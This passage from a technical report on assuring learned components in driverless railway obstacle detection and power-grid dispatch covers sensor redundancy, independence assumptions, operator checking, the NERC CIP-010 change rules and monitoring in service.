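|---|---|---|
| Missed by the camera | 100 | 100 |
| Missed by the lidar | 500 | 500 |
| Missed by both | 5 | 40 |

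Separate test reports for the two channels would give the same miss rates in both cases, so the auditor needs results for both channels from the same encounters.

Channels can share weaknesses even if their sensors work differently. Heavy rain affects both cameras and lidar, and a post can hide a person from both. If the developer trained both channels on the same journeys, the training data for both may lack examples of people lying down. Hunter, McDermid and Burton (2024), in *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems*, warn of rare situations in which a learned component consistently does poorly. A second channel with the same weakness helps least in those situations.

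To show a joint miss rate of at most 0.05% with 95% confidence, the supplier needs about 5,990 independent encounters without a joint miss. The fleet of 200 trains in the earlier example would take about 60 years to collect them. The camera would miss the person in only about 60 of these encounters, and the claim depends on whether the lidar detected the person in all of those. The supplier could stage more scenes that are difficult for the camera, but would then have to show that they resemble the scenes the camera misses in service.

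The supplier could support a claimed miss rate of 0.4% with only about 750 joint encounters without a miss, and would not have to assume independence. That rate would still be less than half the miss rate of the camera alone.

### An assessment of driverless freight trains

*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) relies much more heavily on independence. It models a GoA 4 freight train that travels at up to 120 km/h and has six camera channels in three modules of two. In each module, one channel uses a neural network and the other preferably uses conventional image processing. A module reports an obstacle if either of its channels does, and the train brakes unless all three modules report a clear track.

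Their example assumes that each channel misses 4% of obstacles:

- Both channels in one module miss an obstacle with a probability of 0.04² = 0.0016.
- All three modules miss it with a probability of 0.0016³, or about 4 in a billion.
- The train encounters an obstacle or degraded sensor data twice a day, or 1/12 times an hour.
- The hazard rate is 1/12 × 0.0016³ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour.

This is almost 300 times lower than their limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour, which they associate with SIL 3. (For a single module they state a rate of about 6 × 10⁻⁵, but their own inputs give 1.3 × 10⁻⁴. The final result does not depend on this figure.)

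The calculation assumes that the cameras recognise severe fog, snow or sandstorms and stop the train, and that the channels otherwise miss obstacles independently. Gleirscher and colleagues propose testing independence by identifying the pixels that were essential to each channel's decision and checking for a statistical relationship between the two sets. If there is one, the developer retrains or redesigns the neural network. However, passing this test would not show that the misses are independent, as the hazard rate calculation requires, because two channels that rely on different pixels can both miss obstacles in poor light.

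As an invented example, suppose 10% of obstacles appear at dusk, when each channel misses 31%, and each channel misses 1% of the rest. Each channel's average miss rate is still 4%. Even if the channels fail independently both at dusk and at other times, all six miss the same obstacle in about 1 case in 11,000 (0.1 × 0.31⁶). The hazard rate is then about 7.4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is 74 times the limit and more than 20,000 times the published result.

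At two demands a day, the limit allows all six channels to miss the same obstacle at most about once in 830,000 encounters. Showing this directly would take roughly 2.5 million encounters without a joint miss. The low hazard rate is therefore evidence of what the design could achieve if its channels failed independently, and an assessor should not treat it as a measured property of a train.

Gleirscher and colleagues acknowledge that EN 50129 accepts this kind of redundancy only as protection against random hardware faults. They propose using ANSI/UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products, for the learned part. Their analysis leaves out false alarms, although any of the six channels can stop the train. If each channel raised one false alarm per 100 hours and these never coincided, the train would stop unnecessarily about every 17 hours.

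A follow-up report, *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Peleska, Brüning and colleagues, 2023), proposes a statistical test for the remaining error of a trained network. The test groups possible pictures by how the network processes them and gives an upper confidence limit for the error. Peleska and colleagues conclude that combined sensors can meet the SIL 3 rate and that such freight trains are certifiable today if ANSI/UL 4600 and another newer standard supplement the railway standards. A tested limit for each channel would be better evidence than an assumed 4%, but an assessor would still need evidence of how often the channels fail together.

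### Staff as checkers

NERC's advice leaves the final decision about the generator network to control room staff. A safety case that relies on them to catch bad proposals has to state how often they do.

Boucault and colleagues stress that an organisation's ability to check an output depends on time. With enough time, several specialists can analyse it using different tools. At short notice, only the operators on duty can check it, with the tools in front of them. A dispatcher who receives a new proposal every five minutes sees 96 in an eight-hour shift and has little time to check each one. Jackson and colleagues also consider handing control to a human driver problematic, because people become less attentive during long periods of monitoring.

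The train simulator experiments described earlier did not measure how often drivers working with a detector notice that it has failed to warn them. At night, drivers in the German field experiments usually saw people too late to correct a missed detection at 120 km/h.

An auditor should ask for an experiment in which dispatchers work normal shifts in a simulator and receive some wrong proposals without warning. The errors should include ones that are hard to see, such as the 15 MW overload, and ones that the automatic checker wrongly shows as approved. The report should state which errors the dispatchers caught, how long they took and what information they used. The operator needs 29 independent trials without a missed error to claim with 95% confidence that dispatchers catch at least 90% of such errors. Repeated trials with the same dispatcher are not fully independent.

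Even this result may be too favourable. If one proposal in 10,000 is wrong in service, a dispatcher sees a wrong one about once every 104 shifts, and is probably less alert than someone who has just seen three in a morning. The staff are also not an independent check if their screens use the same wrong line rating as the automatic checker. Multiplying the two miss rates would then repeat the mistake in the freight train example.

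Service records can help if the auditor looks beyond the acceptance rate, because a rate of 99.9% may mean that the neural network is excellent or that staff have stopped checking its proposals. The auditor can recalculate the line flows for a sample of accepted proposals, using independently checked measurements and ratings, and count the overloads that staff let through. This count is needed even if a signed procedure tells staff to review every proposal.

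## Keeping the evidence valid after changes and in service

Suppose the obstacle detector handles 299 test encounters in June without a miss, and in September the supplier retrains it on new recordings. The June report is accurate only for the old version, which the trains no longer carry. Test results, proofs and safety arguments apply to one version of a component in stated conditions, so after every change someone has to work out which of them still hold.

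### What a change invalidates

Retraining can alter every parameter, so a detector that gets better at finding people in fog may start to miss cyclists it used to find. Other changes leave the parameters alone but still affect the results:

| Change | Evidence that may still hold | Evidence to renew |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier retrains the detector | Stored test recordings; how often obstacles appear | Miss rate and false alarm rate |
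| Workshop fits a different camera | How often obstacles appear; braking tests | Miss rate and false alarm rate with the new camera |
| New housing estate opens beside the line | Miss rate in each cell of the operating domain | How often obstacles appear, and in which cells |
| Grid operator adds a transmission line | Accuracy of the existing meters | Proofs and simulated tests of the generator network; the checker's line data |

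After retraining, the supplier can replay the recordings of the 299 encounters through the new version of the detector overnight. This is a fair test if the supplier hasn't used the recordings for training or to choose between versions. After a camera change, the same replay would test the detector on pictures from a camera that is no longer on the train. The supplier then has to stage new encounters, or mount both cameras on one train and show that the detector responds the same way to pictures from both.

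### What CIP-010 counts as a change

CIP-010 is the North American standard for managing changes to grid computers. The version in force, NERC's *CIP-010-4*, requires a baseline for every high- and medium-impact system. A baseline is the recorded, approved configuration with which staff compare later changes. It has five items:

- the operating system or firmware, with its version;
- commercial and open-source software, with its version;
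- custom software;
- open network ports;
- installed security patches.

When a change departs from this baseline, the company has to do the following:

1. It authorises and documents the change.
2. It identifies the security controls under CIP-005 (network boundaries) and CIP-007 (system security) that the change could affect.
3. On a high-impact system, it tests the change before using it in production, where that is technically feasible. If it uses a separate test environment, it records how that environment differs from the real one.
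4. After the change, it verifies that the security controls still work.
5. It updates the baseline within 30 days.

For high-impact systems, the company must also look for unauthorised changes to the baseline at least every 35 days.

The required tests cover only security. A company could record a successful test even if a new version of the generator network overloaded a line in every test case but left the firewall and passwords unchanged. Many companies with high-impact systems already have a test environment for step 3, and running a few thousand load cases in it would add little cost.

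### Can a supplier change the model without changing the baseline?

Ampyx Cyber claims that a supplier can change a model's parameters without changing any of the five baseline items. For a model on the operator's own server, this depends on how the supplier delivers the new parameters. If they arrive as version 4.3 of a commercial product, the version no longer matches the baseline and the operator has to authorise the change. If the program stays at version 4.2 and only the parameter file changes, all five items may stay the same, and the claim is correct.

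Many networks that an operator builds itself can also keep their old baseline entries after retraining, because CIP-010-4 requires the version of commercial software but only a list of custom software. NERC's glossary lists software and data as separate parts of a Cyber Asset, and the baseline has no item for data. An operator can cite this if an auditor objects that a network's parameters are part of the software.

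The next version of the standard, NERC's *CIP-010-5*, will leave this gap open. It drops the required baseline and instead requires companies to authorise changes that "alter the behavior of one or more cyber security controls". A new parameter file for the generator network alters the network's proposals but does not normally alter a security control. NERC lists installing new software as an example of a change that may alter one, so a full product update would probably still need authorisation.

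NERC's *Technical Rationale and Justification for Reliability Standard CIP-010-5* (2024), which is not enforceable, explains that programs increasingly run in containers, self-contained packages that a server can start anywhere without installing them, so a list of installed software describes less of what is running. It also excludes routine signature updates, the files that tell antivirus software what to look for, because they don't alter how the security control behaves. Retraining a learned intrusion detector can change its response to traffic it already handled correctly, which weakens the argument a company could make that new parameters are equally routine. Monitoring for unauthorised software changes is meant to cover executable code, which a parameter file usually isn't.

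CIP-010-5 becomes mandatory on July 1, 2028, according to ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP Monthly Update Letter August 2026* (2026). ReliabilityFirst is one of the six regional entities, so its date should settle the discrepancy in the law firm's account. FERC's order in the Federal Register (2026) lets companies adopt the new standards 6, 12 or 18 months after May 26, 2026, so the first adoption date is in late November 2026.

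### Models that run on a supplier's computers

When the model runs as a remote service, the operator's server sends measurements to the supplier and receives proposals. The operator's baseline might list the program that does this and the port it uses. The supplier can replace the whole model without changing either, so Ampyx Cyber's claim holds for almost any update to a remote model.

If the supplier's computers fall under the CIP standards, they need a baseline too, and the operator has to obtain the evidence for it. FERC's staff doubt that companies can do this for some cloud systems. The equipment maker GE Vernova asked FERC to address cloud services in the 2026 order, but FERC ruled the subject out of scope.

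The operator remains responsible for compliance, so its contract should secure the supplier's help with audits. According to Morgan Lewis' *Virtualization in the CIP Environment* (2026), a law firm's guide, auditors on site may want the supplier's documents by the next morning, or an explanation from its experts. For a learned component, the operator should also ask for notice before every model change and the right to keep the old version until it has tested the new one.

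An operator can check for unannounced changes itself by sending the service the same 500 stored grid states every night and comparing the proposals with the previous night's. If the stored states are a random sample, the check has about a 99% chance of detecting an update that changes 1% of all proposals, but only about a 5% chance of detecting one that changes one in 10,000. The check works only if the service always gives the same answer to the same input, apart from rounding.

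### What a record of behaviour needs

To connect test results with the component in service, a company has to record more than CIP-010 requires. For the generator network, the extra entries might look like this (all values are invented):

| Item | Entry | Change it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter file | Hash 7c1e… | Retraining, or conversion to less precise numbers |
| Training data | Set 2026-05, 412,000 solved cases | Added or missing outages |
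| Grid model | Version 31, with line ratings | New line or corrected rating |
| Thresholds | Checker rejects flows above 95% of rating | Looser checks |
| Test results | No overload in 1,000,000 simulated cases, June 12, hash 7c1e… | Results that belong to another version |

A hash shows whether two files differ, but not by how much. Changing one parameter in its sixth decimal place alters the hash as much as retraining the whole network does, although the smaller change may not affect any proposal. A new hash is therefore a reason to rerun the tests to find out whether the behaviour changed.

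A learned component's behaviour can change while the hash of its parameter file stays the same. Suppose the obstacle detector reports a person when its score exceeds 0.5, and an engineer raises the threshold to 0.7 to reduce false alarms. The detector no longer reports a person with a score of 0.6, but the parameter file hasn't changed. Thresholds, camera settings and the program that prepares the pictures therefore all need their own entries.

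CIP-010-4 also requires companies to verify the source and integrity of commercial and open-source software when the source provides a way to do so. According to NERC, this check should ensure that the software isn't counterfeit and wasn't modified without the supplier's knowledge. A badly trained network would therefore pass the check if it came from the supplier unaltered.

### Retraining and renewed assessment on railways

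Railway software normally changes only every few months or years, because each new assessment takes a long time. Zeller, Waschulzik and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance*, expect learned components to need updates throughout a train's life. They give three reasons: trains encounter problems in service, the surroundings change, or a new law requires additional test cases. MLOps is the practice of running the development and operation of machine learning as one continuous process. Their version, which they outlined for the safe.trAIn project, adds safety assessment to it:

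1. Developers prepare the data, train the model and test it on its own.
2. They combine it with the ordinary software and test both in simulation.
3. They install the result on the train's hardware, connect real sensors and test again.
4. They test it on real track, first in shadow mode and then in control of the train.
5. An independent assessor examines the safety case with the new results.
6. The train enters service and records conditions that the developers had not foreseen. These recordings go into the next version.

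Every retraining would start at step 1 and pass through the assessment at step 5 before release. Zeller and colleagues propose keeping the safety case as a structured model that links each claim to its evidence, so that engineers don't have to rewrite it each time. When the detector's parameters change, engineers could follow the links to find the claims that depend on the old test results.

The process is still an outline. Zeller and colleagues, who all work for Siemens companies, list automating simulation tests and deriving test scenarios from a description of the operating domain as open challenges. Even with automation, it would take almost as long to stage real encounters and for the assessor to read the evidence. If a supplier retrains every three months but field tests and assessment take five (invented figures), new versions will pile up and the supplier will have to skip some. Skipping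 a version is acceptable if it brings only small improvements. If it corrects a dangerous fault, the operator can restrict the old version until the new one is approved, for example by lowering the speed limit in fog.

Regulation 402/2013 requires the proposer to consider earlier small changes when deciding whether the latest one is significant. Ten minor retrainings since the last assessment could together amount to a new detector, so this rule makes it harder for a railway to avoid renewed assessment by treating each retraining as too small to matter.

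### What a year in service can show

Even a detector that nobody has changed can get worse, for example because its lens has become scratched. Operators might expect service records to reveal this, but obstacles are too rare. Suppose 50 trains each run 5,000 hours a year and encounter one obstacle per 10,000 hours (invented figures):

50 × 5,000 / 10,000 = 25 obstacles a year

If the detector's miss rate has risen from 1% to 2%, the chance of a year without a miss has fallen from about 78% (0.99²⁵) to about 60% (0.98²⁵), so such a year is still likely. An assessor who began the year thinking the two miss rates equally probable should, after a year without a miss, be only 56% confident that the detector is still as good as before.

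A single miss doesn't prove deterioration either, since a detector with a 1% miss rate has a 22% chance of at least one miss in 25 encounters. To tell the two rates apart, the operator could count misses over 900 encounters and raise an alarm at 15 misses. This would give a false alarm about 4% of the time and catch the deterioration about 79% of the time. But at 25 encounters a year, reaching 900 would take 36 years, which is longer than many trains stay in service.

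These calculations assume that the operator learns of every miss. Suppose half of all misses go unrecorded because the person jumps clear. A detector that misses 2% would then have the same service record as one that misses 1% under perfect reporting.

### Watching for earlier signs

Operators can collect other signs of trouble more quickly. None of them measures the miss rate directly, so each needs an argument that connects it to the original claim.

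Late detections are the closest substitute for a count of misses. The detector has to report a person by 600 metres, so a report at 610 metres is a near miss even though it counts as a success. If the median distance in the approval tests was 700 metres, about half of the detections in service under similar conditions should be farther away than that. If only 7 of the year's 25 are, a result that low would occur by chance about 2% of the time. The operator then has good reason to inspect the camera, although it still doesn't know how many people the detector misses, because the comparison leaves out anyone the detector never reported.

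Disagreement between sensors provides more data, because a train passes many people beside the track or on platforms. Suppose the lidar reports 4,000 people a year and the camera channel misses 40 of them. If the camera channel misses 80 the next year, something has probably changed. The camera may have got worse, or the lidar may have started to report posts as people, so somebody has to check the recordings. A steady rate of disagreement is only weak support for the 1% claim, because a person missed by both channels causes no disagreement, and people on a platform differ from a person lying between the rails.

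The inputs are the largest source of data. At ten pictures a second, the fleet records nine billion pictures a year, and a program can track their brightness, contrast and similarity to the training data. This might reveal a dirty lens within hours. But many shifts are harmless, such as the first snow on a line whose detector the supplier trained on pictures of snow. Some dangerous changes are too small to affect an average. For example, the overall statistics will barely change if a new kind of cargo bike appears at one crossing and the detector fails to recognise it.

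To renew the original claim, the operator needs more encounters with known obstacles. It could stage 299 every year, using dummies and trains from the normal fleet. This would cost much more than reading logs, but it would give a miss rate for the equipment as it is now.

Monitoring is much more informative for the generator network, because the operator can check every proposal and count the overloads. A year without an overload is direct evidence of how the network behaves under the loads and outages that occurred that year, but provides little evidence of how it would behave under other outages.

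Who does the monitoring also affects how much an auditor can rely on it. *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications* (Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes continuous monitoring, in which managers check their own processes, from continuous auditing, in which internal auditors continually assess risks and controls. Both depend on logs. For either example, the log should record the model version with each output, or nobody will be able to tell which version produced an error.

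### A track inspection waiver tied to field data

American regulators have made sharing field data a condition of permission in a related area. In December 2025, the US transportation secretary announced that FRA had approved a five-year waiver for automated track inspection. Matthew Leffler, a transportation lawyer, describes the terms in an opinion column for FreightWaves, a freight industry news site. Federal rules require people to inspect track visually, often twice a week on busy main lines. The waiver lets railroads reduce some of these inspections if they use automated equipment. People must still verify key findings, and the railroads must share data so that FRA can study the results.

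The equipment travels on ordinary freight trains or special cars. It uses lasers, cameras and other sensors, sometimes including ground-penetrating radar, to measure the distance between the rails, their alignment and the shape of the track under a loaded train. Comparing a measured distance with a written limit does not require a learned component, and Leffler mentions none. Software that recognised cracks in photographs might contain one, but the waiver as he describes it is not a precedent for approving such software. It is more useful as an example of how a regulator can grant temporary permission and collect evidence while it lasts.

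CSX, a large freight railroad, planned to start using the waiver on July 1, 2026, on more than 3,000 route miles. Its equipment was to include nine autonomous boxcars, two traditional measuring cars and a system mounted on a locomotive.

The Association of American Railroads, an industry group, says that automated inspection has "in some cases" reduced track geometry defects by 90%. That figure measures the defects left after inspection and repair, so it isn't a detection rate, and "in some cases" may refer to the best results. It also covers only geometry. Some rail unions object that automated systems miss other problems that trained workers notice, such as surface defects and vegetation, and fear that railroads will eventually employ fewer inspectors. The FRA says the technology assists inspectors and does not replace them. Lawmakers have proposed bills that would keep both automated and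 human inspection mandatory.

Field data could test the unions' technical objection, but verifying the defects the equipment reports is not enough. An inspector who visits a reported defect can identify a false alarm. Finding missed defects requires people to inspect track that the equipment passed as sound, and the waiver reduces how often they do that. FRA could have inspectors check a random sample of this track, without telling them what the equipment found, and compare the results.

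Such a check is feasible because a worn rail is still there the next day, and a large network has many defects to count. An obstacle detector's misses are harder to verify, since a person on the track may be gone within seconds. The 50 trains above would also meet only about 125 obstacles in five years, so a regulator that wanted to approve the detector for a trial period on similar terms would have to require staged encounters as well as service data.
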